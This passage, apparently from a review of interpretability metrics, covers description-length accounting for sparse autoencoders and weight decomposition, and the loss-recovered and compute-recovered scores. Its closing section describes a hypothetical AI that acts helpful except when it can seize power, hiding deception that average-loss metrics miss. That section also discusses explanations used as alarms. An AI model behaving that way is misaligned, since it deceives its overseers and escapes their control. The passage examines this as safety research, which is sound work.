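The fourth step replaces the upper bound with a more exact count. An on-or-off feature that is active with probability p has entropy H(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)). If it is active on one token in a thousand, it takes an average of 0.011 bits per token, although naming it takes many bits when it is active. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it requires training a set of SAEs to select one.

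They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, at a mean squared error of 0.015 on test images. Rounding the strengths to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments that could belong to almost any digit, and their descriptions were long because each image needed many strengths. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Their descriptions were also long, because naming an entry in a larger dictionary takes more bits. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose features were longer line segments and strokes that several digits share.

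This is the method's best result, since people would describe a written digit by its strokes and nothing in the procedure refers to strokes. But it is a small result, because the SAEs compressed images rather than a network's activations, and the researchers judged the features by looking at them. The count also left out the dictionary. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so a dictionary of 1,000 features at 8 bits per number adds about 105 bits per image. Including it would move the optimum towards narrower SAEs, and the digit-like features would do even worse.

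Anthropic's interpretability team has treated the shape of the curve as a sign that the data has a true set of features. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of preliminary research notes, the team suggested defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations. They created artificial data by projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, and they counted the information in both the dictionary and the strengths. When they plotted error against total information, the curve bounced back where the dictionary had as many entries as there were true features. They wrote that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

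Ayonrinde and colleagues report a similar bounce on MNIST, but it is weaker evidence than the bounce in artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answer. The curve has to turn upwards at some width whether or not the data has a true set of parts, because log2(D) grows without limit, while the average number of active features cannot fall much below one if most inputs are to have a description.

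### Why fewest features is not shortest

An SAE can reduce L0 by adding a feature for a combination of features it already has. For example, suppose two on/off features, A and B, are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE could keep A and B and use both when they occur together, or it could replace them with three features that never overlap: "A without B", "B without A" and "A with B". Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, but the split version always has the lower L0 because it never needs two features at once.

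| How often A and B occur together | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 9% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. Keeping them as two features then takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits, and splitting them into three takes 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. Keeping two features gives the shorter description, though splitting gives a lower L0. If A and B occur together on 9% of tokens, splitting takes only 2 × H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598 bits, compared with 0.938 for keeping two features. The two descriptions are equally long when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

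In language models, this is called feature splitting. Researchers found dozens of features in an SAE that all represented the letter P in different contexts. Description length gives a definite rule for when a split is worthwhile, though it allows splits fairly readily.

The example also assumes that A and B are always equally strong. If their strengths vary separately, a single direction for "A with B" cannot reproduce both, and the split adds error. This is one reason to expect that real features cannot easily be combined. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop this idea into a theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that some dictionary of M features describes every input exactly, using at most K features for each, and that the inputs combine these features in sufficiently varied ways and strengths. They also require the directions in any rival dictionary to be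 distinct enough for the features to be recoverable. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly using fewer than K features for each, and any dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K of them on some input.

Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That requires both "sidewalktree" and a word for the absence of a sidewalk, so the person might as well have learned "tree" and "sidewalk".

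Peng and colleagues call K the description length, but it is a maximum number of features, not an average number of bits. Their theorem also assumes that a sparse dictionary exists, which is disputed. They derive testable predictions from a related theorem for dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. About 70% of the features recovered by SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data.

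They also examined hierarchies of broad and narrow features, such as places and species. Sometimes a broad feature became harder to find as the SAE grew, then returned in still larger ones. SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 features were best at recovering every level. Feature splitting may thus be partly a problem of intermediate sizes. If so, choosing a narrower SAE to avoid it, as one might when looking for the shortest description, would lose both the narrow features and some of the broad ones. Nobody has yet run the five-step procedure over such a range of sizes on a large language model and reported which size gives the shortest description.

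### What a hierarchy saves

Every bird is an animal, so a feature for "animal" is active whenever a feature for "bird" is. Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals and 5% concern birds. An ordinary SAE trained for a low L0 would learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together, and sending both takes 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging the features in a tree instead. The sender first transmits whether "animal" is active and, if it is, then transmits whether the animal is a bird. This takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5) = 0.569 bits.

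The tree always gives the shorter description, but here it saves under 1%. The saving is noticeable only for common features. If half of all tokens concerned animals and a quarter concerned birds, the description would take 1.62 bits without the tree and 1.50 with it. The stronger argument for the tree is that it includes the natural concept "animal" using fewer bits. Sending "animal" and "bird" as separate features without the tree takes H(0.1) + H(0.05) = 0.755 bits. Training an SAE for low L0 doesn't favor keeping "animal" either way, since even the tree raises L0 from 0.10 to 0.15. The receiver also has to know the tree, so its structure should count toward the decoder's description length.

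### Independent additivity

A short code can be unreadable, and Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition to exclude codes of that kind. An explanation has independent additivity if the explanation of several features together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

e(z) ≈ e(z1) + e(z2) + …

The meaning of "sum" depends on the kind of explanation. For vectors it is ordinary addition, while for words it might be putting "big", "blue" and "ball" next to each other. The condition is needed because a dictionary of 25,000 features has 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to study, so a person must be able to learn what each feature does without checking what the others are doing. A linear decoder satisfies the condition because it only adds up directions, but a decoder that combines features nonlinearly generally does not. Trees also satisfy it if one treats a whole tree as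 the unit to be understood.

Independent additivity also determines how to count bits. If each feature has its own explanation, it must also be encoded separately, so the total length is the sum of the lengths of the features' codes. The fourth step of the procedure therefore adds up separate entropies.

The condition does not follow from the minimum description length principle, and it usually makes descriptions longer. In the example where A and B occur together on 9% of tokens, there are four possible states: both active, only A, only B, and neither. A code that sends the state as a single symbol takes 0.595 bits, less than either version in the table. Its length is the same whether the dictionary has two features or three, since both dictionaries distinguish the same four states. Feature splitting changes the description length only because the sender must code each feature separately.

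If any decoder were allowed, an SAE would not be the shortest description. As with the trace, sending the text and the network would be far shorter. Excluding the fixed number of bits needed to send GPT-2's lower layers, that message is about 90 times shorter than the SAE's, but it leaves the receiver with the same unexplained network. The definition of the minimum avoids this by considering only SAEs.

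Independent additivity is a sensible restriction for an account that people are supposed to read, but it means the readability comes partly from the restriction and not from the compression. The restriction doesn't guarantee readability either. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that raw activations are too entangled to interpret, yet they also count them as satisfying independent additivity, since adding up 768 coordinates is a linear operation. The one-hot dictionary satisfies it too. Neither the condition nor the bit count accounts for how much a reader can hold in mind.

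### Whether shorter descriptions have clearer features

Even with a linear decoder, the features that give the shortest description need not correspond to single concepts. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study a simplified model in which the true concepts are known and the SAE has too few features to represent them all. They measure description length by L0 alone and treat the dictionary as shared in advance. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead measures length by the sum of the feature strengths. Neither measure counts the extra bits needed to identify a feature in a larger dictionary.

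Suppose there are three concepts but room for only two features. The first two concepts occur together on 9% of inputs, and each occurs alone on 1%. The third never occurs with the others and has its own feature. If the remaining feature represents only the second concept, the reconstruction lacks the first concept on the 9% of inputs where both occur. If it represents the sum of the two, the reconstruction is exact on that 9% but wrong on the 1% where the second occurs alone. Both choices are equally wrong when the first occurs alone, so the mixed feature gives lower error without a longer description. Mencattini and colleagues prove that an SAE restricted to single concepts can never do better than an unrestricted one, and that in cases like this it must have either more features or more error.

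The proof that such mixtures do better depends on strong assumptions, including that concepts are at right angles to each other and have strengths of exactly zero or one. Even without these assumptions, restricting the set of SAEs cannot shorten the best description, because a search over fewer SAEs cannot find a better one. This holds for description length in bits as well as for L0.

Mencattini and colleagues then used their theory to test nine existing measures of SAE quality on SAEs for Gemma, a family of language models from Google. They compared pairs in which one SAE had a lower L0, a lower error or both, and was higher on neither. By their theory, a good measure should not score that SAE's features as clearer than the other's. AutoInterp, in which a language model judges how well the features can be explained, did so in 89% of pairs. They conclude that AutoInterp is unreliable.

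That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Their theorem concerns the clearest features any SAE could have at a given description length and error, but the SAEs in the comparison were not trained to reach that limit. The same result can also support Ayonrinde and colleagues, because the SAEs that described the activations more briefly and accurately usually had features that were easier for a language model to explain.

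## Counting the bits of a description in terms of weight components

A list of active features describes what a network has computed at one layer, but not the weights that computed it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) applies a similar bit count to the weights. The method splits them into simple components that add up to the original weights, so that each input needs only a few components. Braun and colleagues propose defining a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description per input.

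### The cost of one active component

The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, which consists of two directions. It measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction and adds that much of the other direction to the output. Describing a rank-one component of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has 2.36 million. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

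Suppose a network consists of C rank-one components, and a sender wants to report how much each one affected the output on a particular input. As with an SAE's features, the sender lists only the few that had any effect, using log2(C) bits to identify each component and α bits to give the strength of its effect.

A mechanism may need several rank-one pieces, possibly in different layers. If two pieces are always active together, listing them separately takes 2 log2(C) + 2α bits. Treating them as one component saves a name, so the cost falls to log2(C) + 2α. In general, the description length for one input is the sum, over the active components, of

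log2(C) + α × rank,

where a component's rank is its total across all the network's matrices. Nothing else about a component's complexity enters the count.

Braun and colleagues introduce α as the number of bits for a strength, but they treat it as a setting for the researcher to choose. At α = 0, the shortest description merges everything into a single component, the original network, which takes zero bits because it needs no name. As α grows, merging shortens the description only for pieces that almost always occur together, and in the limit every component has rank one.

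The number of active components and their rank both change in whole steps, so a network cannot be trained on this formula directly. Braun and colleagues replaced both with smooth substitutes, and with extensive tuning their method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

### Applying the count to a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). The model has four layers and 67 million weights, the same dimensions as the example used earlier to compare weights, activations and trace. They left out the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, and split the other 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, into rank-one components.

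A separate network is trained to estimate the causal importance of every component at every position in the text. An importance of 0 means that removing the component should leave the output unchanged, and an importance of 1 means that the output depends on it. The minimality loss raises each importance to a power p, sums the results and averages over positions. When p is close to zero, every component with nonzero importance adds about 1, so the loss approximates L0. Training starts at p = 2 and ends at p = 0.4. An importance of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 at the start but 0.40 at the end, which puts more pressure on small values to reach zero.

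It is easy to get a short list of active components by cheating with a lookup table, like the one-hot dictionary for SAEs. One could create a separate component for every position in the training data, choose each to give the right output at its position, and add one last component to make the total match the original weights. The model trained on about 52 billion positions, so naming the single active component would take only 36 bits.

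Bushnaq and colleagues rule out a lookup table with a causal test. The output must stay nearly the same when they remove any combination of the unimportant components, fully or partly. A lookup table fails because the components it creates for other positions disrupt the output whenever some of them remain active. During training, they test random combinations and combinations that an optimizer selects to disrupt the output most. The resulting components pass only partly, because a long enough search still finds combinations that ruin the output.

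The method started with 38,912 components and used 9,972 of them, counting a component as used if its average importance was above one in a million. A position needs 205 components on average, or 2.1% of those in use. Listing these 205 in order takes 205 × log2(9,972), or about 2,720 bits. Encoding them as an unordered set takes about 1,440 bits.

Even that is more than necessary, because some components are almost always active. Two attention components in the second layer are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. A list uses 13.3 bits to name each of them, but a code based on their frequencies would need about 0.2 bits for both together.

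The formula from Braun and colleagues gives another way to judge the result. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so the undivided network has a total rank of at most 18,432, and its description takes up to 18,432α bits per position. The split network's description takes 2,720 + 205α bits per position. If every matrix has full rank, the split network has the shorter description when α exceeds about 0.15 bits.

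### Short for each input, but not in total

The names are useful only to a receiver who already has the components. Each component of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers and each component of an MLP matrix has 3,840, which gives the ranges below.

| What the sender transmits | Numbers | Bits, at 16 per number |
|---|---|---|
| Names of 205 components, as a list | – | 2,720 |
| Names of 205 components, as a set | – | 1,440 |
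| The 205 components themselves | 0.3–0.8 million | 5–13 million |
| All 9,972 components in use | 15–38 million | 245–613 million |
| The 24 original matrices | 28 million | 453 million |

To find which weights produced the prediction at a single position, one has to examine only 1–3% as many numbers as the matrices contain. A description of the whole network, however, may be no smaller than the network itself. In the second layer, 386 of the 848 components in use belong to attention matrices. If the other layers had the same mix, all the components together would hold about 28 million numbers, the same as the original weights.

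The total also depends on which components count as in use. When Bushnaq and colleagues counted only components that were active at least once per million tokens, they found 6,500–7,000, which would hold 10–27 million numbers. But the components only approximately add up to the original weights, so sending the exact weights would also require sending the differences, another 28 million numbers, though small ones.

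Whatever their exact number, the bits that describe the set of components are counted only once, so over a billion tokens they add less than one bit per token. The set also doesn't seem to grow when more components are available. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. An SAE's dictionary, by contrast, can keep growing by splitting features.

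None of these counts include the network that estimates causal importance. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. A sender who transmits the list for every position doesn't need to send this network, but the receiver then learns which components matter at each position without learning any rule that predicts them. At 16 bits per weight, the network takes as many bits as the lists for about three million positions.

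### Grouping components that work together

So far each rank-one component has counted as a separate part, even if it always works with others. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a step that groups them by minimum description length. If there are k groups, the total cost is the sum, over all groups, of

s × (log2(k) + α × rank),

where s is the number of positions at which at least one member of the group is active. This is the earlier formula added up over a dataset, but they justify it differently. They imagine two kinds of receiver. One gets descriptions for a whole dataset and already has the groups, so the sender only has to name the active ones at log2(k) bits each. The other gets the description of a single position and has no dictionary, so the sender has to transmit the matrices themselves, whose size is proportional to their rank. Here α expresses how much the researcher cares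 about the second receiver compared with the first.

Suppose two rank-one components are each active at 1,000 positions, there are 9,972 groups, and α = 5. Describing the components separately takes 2,000 × (13.3 + 5), or about 36,600 bits. If they are active together at 600 positions, a merged group is active at 1,400 and takes 1,400 × (13.3 + 10), or about 32,600 bits, so merging them saves bits. If they are active together at only 300 positions, the merged group is active at 1,700 and takes about 39,600 bits, so keeping them separate is better.

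In general, merging two equally common rank-one components shortens the description if

α < c / (1 − c) × log2(k) / 2,

where c is the share of one component's active positions at which the other is active too. With k = 9,972, two components merge at an overlap above 13% if α = 1, above 43% if α = 5, and above 90% if α = 60. The number of mechanisms one finds in the network therefore depends heavily on α, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully. They rarely used the groups in their analyses, because they found the rank-one components interpretable enough without them.

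The procedure starts with every component in its own group and merges pairs until only one group is left. At each step it picks a merge at random, mostly from the few that give the shortest descriptions, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. The final grouping is the one reached just before further merging would lengthen the description. The procedure compares activity only at the same position in the text. Attention often involves one component at the current word and another at an earlier word, and the procedure would keep such a pair apart even if neither was ever active without the other.

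### When a rank-one component is not simple

All of these counts treat rank as the measure of a component's complexity. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an intermediate version of the method, argued that a separate simplicity loss was unnecessary because its components already had rank one. The 2026 paper withdraws that claim because a single rank-one component can carry two unrelated circuits.

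Suppose circuit A reads from direction v1, circuit B reads from direction v2, and both write to the same direction u. Their sum reads from v1 + v2 and writes to u, so it also has rank one. If no input requires both circuits at once, the combined component acts as A on some inputs and as B on others. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some components that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed strongly along the component's reading direction and the other when they pointed strongly against it.

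The minimality loss doesn't favour separating the two circuits, since one component is active on each input either way. Counting the bits needed to name the active component even favours combining them. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers 21 neurons wide and just one circuit is active at a time. The circuits fall into eight groups of eight, and the circuits in each group sum to another rank-one matrix. Naming one of the 64 circuits takes 6 bits. Naming one of the eight combined components takes only 3, because it leaves out which of the group's eight circuits the network used.

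They address this with a frequency penalty. Each component's penalty is f, the share of positions at which it is active, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of positions in the batch at which it is active, so it grows roughly as f log2(f). A training batch has 32,768 positions. If A and B are each active at a different quarter of them, the combined component is active at half, or 16,384, and its penalty is 0.5 × log2(16,384) = 7.0. As two separate components, their penalties total 2 × 0.25 × log2(8,192) = 6.5. The penalty therefore favours splitting circuits that rarely occur together.

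Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm with an argument about precision. Rounding a component's numbers to b bits introduces an error proportional to 2^(−b). They assume this error matters only at positions where the component is active and does about the same harm at each. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the total harm is proportional to the number of active positions times 2^(−2b). To keep the total harm below a fixed limit, b must grow as half the base-2 logarithm of the number of active positions. A component that is active a thousand times as often as another therefore needs about 5 more bits per number.

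This argument explains the logarithm better than the factor of f in front of it. That factor appears only if we count a component's numbers again at every position that uses the component. If the sender transmits the components once, two separate components need almost twice as many numbers as one combined component, so the combined one gives the shorter message. The penalty therefore makes sense for a reader who studies one input at a time, but not for someone who wants the shortest complete account of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty's form largely by trial and error.

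They want a short description of the computation in a forward pass, and they call the length of the parameters used in it "merely a proxy measure". The rank limit and the frequency penalty are further proxies, for the simplicity of each component. They have no reason to think these are the best proxies, and they say that no principled, general-purpose measure of a component's simplicity exists yet. Braun and colleagues had already pointed out that the same computation may get a higher rank if the network spreads it over two layers instead of one. They speculated that a variant of the local learning coefficient might avoid this.

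Describing a network's parameters explains its computation least well at the nonlinearities. For example, a neuron might output its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If one active component contributes +2 to the input and another −3, the neuron outputs 0, although the first component alone would have made it output 2. The names of the two components aren't enough to work this out. The 205 components active at an average position form about 21,000 pairs, and a list of the components doesn't show which pairs interact or how. Bushnaq and colleagues studied such interactions in the MLPs and found early signs that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but have not yet turned the components into a full account of the computation.

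## How much of the model's performance an explanation recovers

A list of 205 components describes what a language model does at one position only if those components can do the same job without the others. Researchers test this by ablating everything outside the explanation and measuring how much the loss rises. A rise of 0.3 nats per token is hard to judge on its own, so they convert it into a score. Two scores are in use, and they can differ widely. The same explanation can recover 96% of the loss and 8% of the pretraining compute.

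### Loss recovered

Loss recovered compares the explanation with the full model and with a deliberately bad baseline:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − explanation's loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

If the loss is 13 nats for the baseline, 3 for the explanation and 2 for the model, the explanation recovers 10 of the 11 nats between the baseline and the model, or 91%. The score is negative if the explanation does worse than the baseline, and above 100% if it predicts the text better than the model does.

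Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made early use of this measure in *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from 2022. A hypothesis about how a network works implies that some activations don't matter for a given behaviour. Causal scrubbing replaces those activations with ones from other, randomly chosen inputs and checks whether the network still shows the behaviour.

The post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests a well-known hypothesis on a two-layer model. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, the head can complete "Durs" with "ley". On tokens where this tends to help, the model's loss was 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads a different text raised the loss to 0.213, which served as the baseline.

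The standard account consists of three claims about where induction heads get their information. Tested separately, the claims recovered 90%, 79% and 51% of the 0.053 difference, but together they recovered only 35%. Allowing the heads to draw on more sources raised this to 91% but made the hypothesis less specific. A more specific hypothesis then recovered 86%.

The score of 35% is informative because the baseline damages only two heads. If the baseline had been uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens, which has a loss of 10.8 nats, the standard account would have scored 99.7% and the model with its induction heads scrambled would have scored 99.5%.

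### How the baseline changes the score

Most baselines come from ablation. Researchers can set activations to zero or to their average, or resample them from another input, as causal scrubbing does. Zero and the average may both be values the network never produces, so using them can reduce performance by an arbitrary amount.

Zeroing part of a network can also do too little damage. Suppose a backup part takes over whenever the main part outputs nothing. Zeroing the main part activates the backup, so the main part looks unimportant. Resampling the main part's output introduces wrong information without activating the backup, so the loss rises.

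Resampling doesn't settle which baseline should count as 0% recovered, however. Redwood also studied a model that judges whether a sequence of brackets balances, and used as its baseline the loss when the model's outputs are randomly paired with the answers to other sequences. Confident predictions have a much higher loss under this pairing than uncertain ones. One explanation recovered 72% of the loss and had a loss of 1.22 nats. Since 26% of the sequences were balanced, always giving a 26% probability that a sequence balances would have had a loss of 0.573 nats. Against that baseline, the explanation would have scored about −113%, if the model's own loss was close to zero.

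The researchers agreed that they should have reported the constant guess. They still thought the explanation was meaningful, because it would probably beat the constant guess after an adjustment for the extreme confidence it inherits from the model. They may be right, but a reader who saw only the 72% would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

For SAEs, the usual baseline is zero ablation. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the calculation as three forward passes: one with the original activations, one with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and one with zeros. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses the same formula, as do *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Some researchers consider zero ablation a poor baseline and use it mainly for continuity with earlier work.

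Zeroing the residual stream partway through a model destroys nearly everything the model has computed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that even a very poor explanation can score high against this baseline. Scores also bunch together near the top. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of SAE recovered 97.2% of the loss after training on 5 million tokens and 97.7% after 50 million. These SAEs had about 1,900 and 2,000 features active on an average input, so their high scores did not require a compact explanation.

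A small error in the reconstructed activations doesn't guarantee a small increase in the model's loss. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a personal research log, reports an SAE that explained 96% of the variance in a layer of a 410-million-parameter model but raised the model's loss by 77%. A few directions account for most of the variance in that layer, so an SAE can score well by reconstructing those directions while missing smaller differences that matter for the prediction. The SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, and longer training greatly reduced the damage in similar cases, so such a large increase may not be typical.

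The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into components illustrates how much the score can depend on the baseline. The full model's loss is 2.71 nats, and it rises to 3.02 when only the components with an estimated causal importance above 0.5 are kept. Uniform guessing over the model's 50,277 tokens gives a loss of 10.83. The other baselines in the table are hypothetical.

| Baseline | Baseline loss, nats | Loss recovered |
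|---|---|---|
| Ablation that wrecks the model | 13 | 97% |
| Uniform guessing | 10.83 | 96% |
| Ablation with a moderate effect | 5 | 86% |
| Ablation with a mild effect | 3.5 | 61% |

The explanation is the same in every row, so a percentage of loss recovered means little without the baseline's loss and the model's own loss.

### Pretraining compute recovered

Gao and colleagues suggested instead measuring the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, about five-sixths of the way through the network. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against zero ablation, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

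Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the figure from their model's training curve. They found the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the explanation, and reported the share of total compute it had used by then. They did this for several ways of choosing which components to keep. The table also gives the loss recovered relative to uniform guessing.

| Components kept | Loss, nats | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
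|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 98% | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97% | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 97% | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 97% | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96% | 8.0% |

Even keeping all the components loses some performance, because they only approximately add up to the original weights. The loss is 0.01 nats higher, which equals the improvement from the last 18% of training.

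The two scores describe the same point on the training curve, one by how far the loss had fallen and the other by how much training that took. They differ because a model's loss falls very fast at first and then very slowly. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss starts near 10.83 nats. After 8% of the training compute, this model's loss had fallen to 3.02 nats. That drop of 7.81 nats is 96% of the 8.12 nats by which the loss fell over all of training.

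The remaining 92% of training lowered the loss by only 0.31 nats, and an explanation with a loss of 3.02 lacks an improvement of that size. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that such late gains matter more than their size suggests. He thinks a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, and that an SAE could miss half or even 90% of a model's features while raising the loss by a small fraction of a nat. If he is right, loss recovered greatly overstates how much of the mechanism an explanation has captured.

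The "pretraining compute recovered" metric corrects for this, but it requires either checkpoints from the original training run or a reliable curve relating compute to loss, and outsiders often have neither. It also varies with where the SAE is inserted, because replacing the output of an attention layer barely affects the loss, while replacing the residual stream affects it most.

The score also depends on how long the original model trained. The small model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per weight, while the rule of thumb is 20. Training that far past the usual point lowers the loss only slightly, so a small shortfall in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute. A smaller model, or one trained from the start on a shorter schedule, might well reach 3.02 nats with less than 8% of the compute.

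For these reasons, the 8–27% for the small model's masked versions and the 10% for GPT-4 are only loosely comparable. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their result favourable because they replaced 24 matrices throughout the model, while the GPT-4 figure comes from replacing activations at a single layer. But a 67-million-parameter model has much less performance to lose. As of April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no other method with a published figure, so it is hard to judge whether explanations of newer frontier models do better. Bushnaq guessed that the figure for most SAEs was 1–10%, or worse.

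### The shortfall in bits

Minimum description length provides a scale that needs no baseline. In a two-part code for text, the length of the second part is the total loss. Encoding the text takes 2.71 nats (3.91 bits) per token with the original model and 3.02 nats (4.36 bits) with the explanation, an increase of 0.31 nats (about 0.45 bits) per token.

Over a billion tokens, this comes to about 450 million bits, roughly the size of the 24 original matrices at 16 bits per weight. For more text than that, sending the original matrices would take fewer bits in total, even if the components took none.

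The 0.45-bit figure also depends on the receiver knowing which components to use at each position. Sending that list takes well over a thousand bits per position. Sending the network that estimates causal importance instead wouldn't work, because it needs the whole passage as input, and a receiver decoding one token at a time doesn't have the later tokens yet. The choice of components could also, in principle, contain hints about the token being predicted. The shortfall therefore only approximates the length of the second part of the code, and probably underestimates it.

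An explanation of a network should reproduce the network's predictions, including its mistakes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this directly, unlike the loss on real text. It is the average number of extra bits needed to send tokens drawn from the model's predictions when the encoding uses the explanation's probabilities instead of the model's.

Suppose the next token is A 90% of the time and B otherwise. The model gives each a probability of 1/2, and an explanation of the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The model's loss is 1 bit and the explanation's is 0.47 bits, so the explanation recovers more than 100% of the loss. Yet it describes the model incorrectly, with a KL divergence of 0.74 bits between the model's predictions and its own. The rise in loss equals the KL divergence when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, and a good language model comes fairly close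 to that on average. But an explanation can raise the loss on some texts and lower it on others, and these changes cancel in the average. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative at any position.

KL divergence doesn't measure the share of a model's mechanisms that an explanation gets right. Bushnaq points out that the same divergence probably means more of the model's mechanisms have been destroyed in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, since a twentieth of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to predict most common tokens roughly correctly.

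### The average case and the worst case

All of these numbers are averages over ordinary text. For an explanation in terms of components, the result also depends heavily on how the unimportant components to ablate are chosen. When Bushnaq and colleagues weakened them at random, the loss rose by only 0.13 nats. It rose far more when an optimizer searched for the most disruptive combination, and the increase grew with the number of search steps.

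| Optimization steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the ablated model could still write text that made some sense. Uniform guessing has a KL divergence of at most 10.83 nats from the original model. By 160 steps, the ablated model's divergence is far higher than that because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

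Explanations of single inputs must be somewhat robust if they are to add up to an explanation of the whole network. Suppose one set of components explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains its output on another. An explanation that covers both texts has to contain both sets, so the two explanations can be combined only if the sets together still give the right output on each text.

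Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless don't want complete robustness, because unused circuits produce a little random noise, which normally mostly cancels out. Suppose 10,000 unused components each randomly add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. With all of them on, the total is typically around 1 in size. An adversary who removes only the negative contributions raises it to about 50. To be robust to this, an explanation would have to list nearly all the components as important on every input, so it would no longer be short.

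They suggest asking which ablations a researcher might realistically perform, and on which inputs. They call an explanation "mostly mechanistically faithful" if it fails only for extremely rare combinations of ablations and inputs, and they think the much shorter description is usually worth those rare failures.

This is a reasonable answer to the toy case, but it's unclear how much of the failure in the table we can dismiss for the same reason. The number of optimization steps doesn't show whether a combination of components would come up in practice. A more relevant test would add the components that matter on other texts, since joining explanations requires adding them. Bushnaq and colleagues propose focusing the adversary on such combinations in future work. They also say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and suspect it could be made much more robust.

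### Behaviour too rare to affect the average

An explanation can also fail completely on rare inputs with little effect on the average. Suppose a model does something unexpected on one token in a million, and the explanation's loss there is 20 nats higher than the model's. The average loss rises by 0.00002 nats. For the small language model, loss recovered against uniform guessing would fall by about 0.0002 percentage points.

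Some AI safety researchers consider this a serious flaw. They imagine a highly capable AI system that behaves like a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize power. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for all of the loss on ordinary inputs, but relying on the system would still be disastrous. Nobody knows in advance which inputs matter, so a guarantee of safety would require explaining all of the loss on every possible input. This would not be necessary if developers deployed the explanation in place of the system, because an explanation that lacks the hidden behaviour cannot produce it.

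Others reply that researchers hope to identify a dangerous system by reading the explanation, not from the score alone. If a model has a mechanism that checks for a chance to seize power, that mechanism should be visible in the explanation. A related proposal is to use an explanation as an alarm that flags any input on which the model behaves in a way the explanation doesn't cover.

They also argue that a high score on predicting ordinary text is hard to get without real understanding. For tasks such as modular addition, people already know a rule that gives the right outputs, so a high score is easy to get unless a test such as causal scrubbing compares the rule with the network's internals. No one has such a rule for ordinary text, so explaining 99.9% of the loss there in terms a person can follow would be a major achievement. A deceptive system would probably have to consider, on a fair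 share of inputs, whether to deceive, so an explanation that good should include that reasoning.

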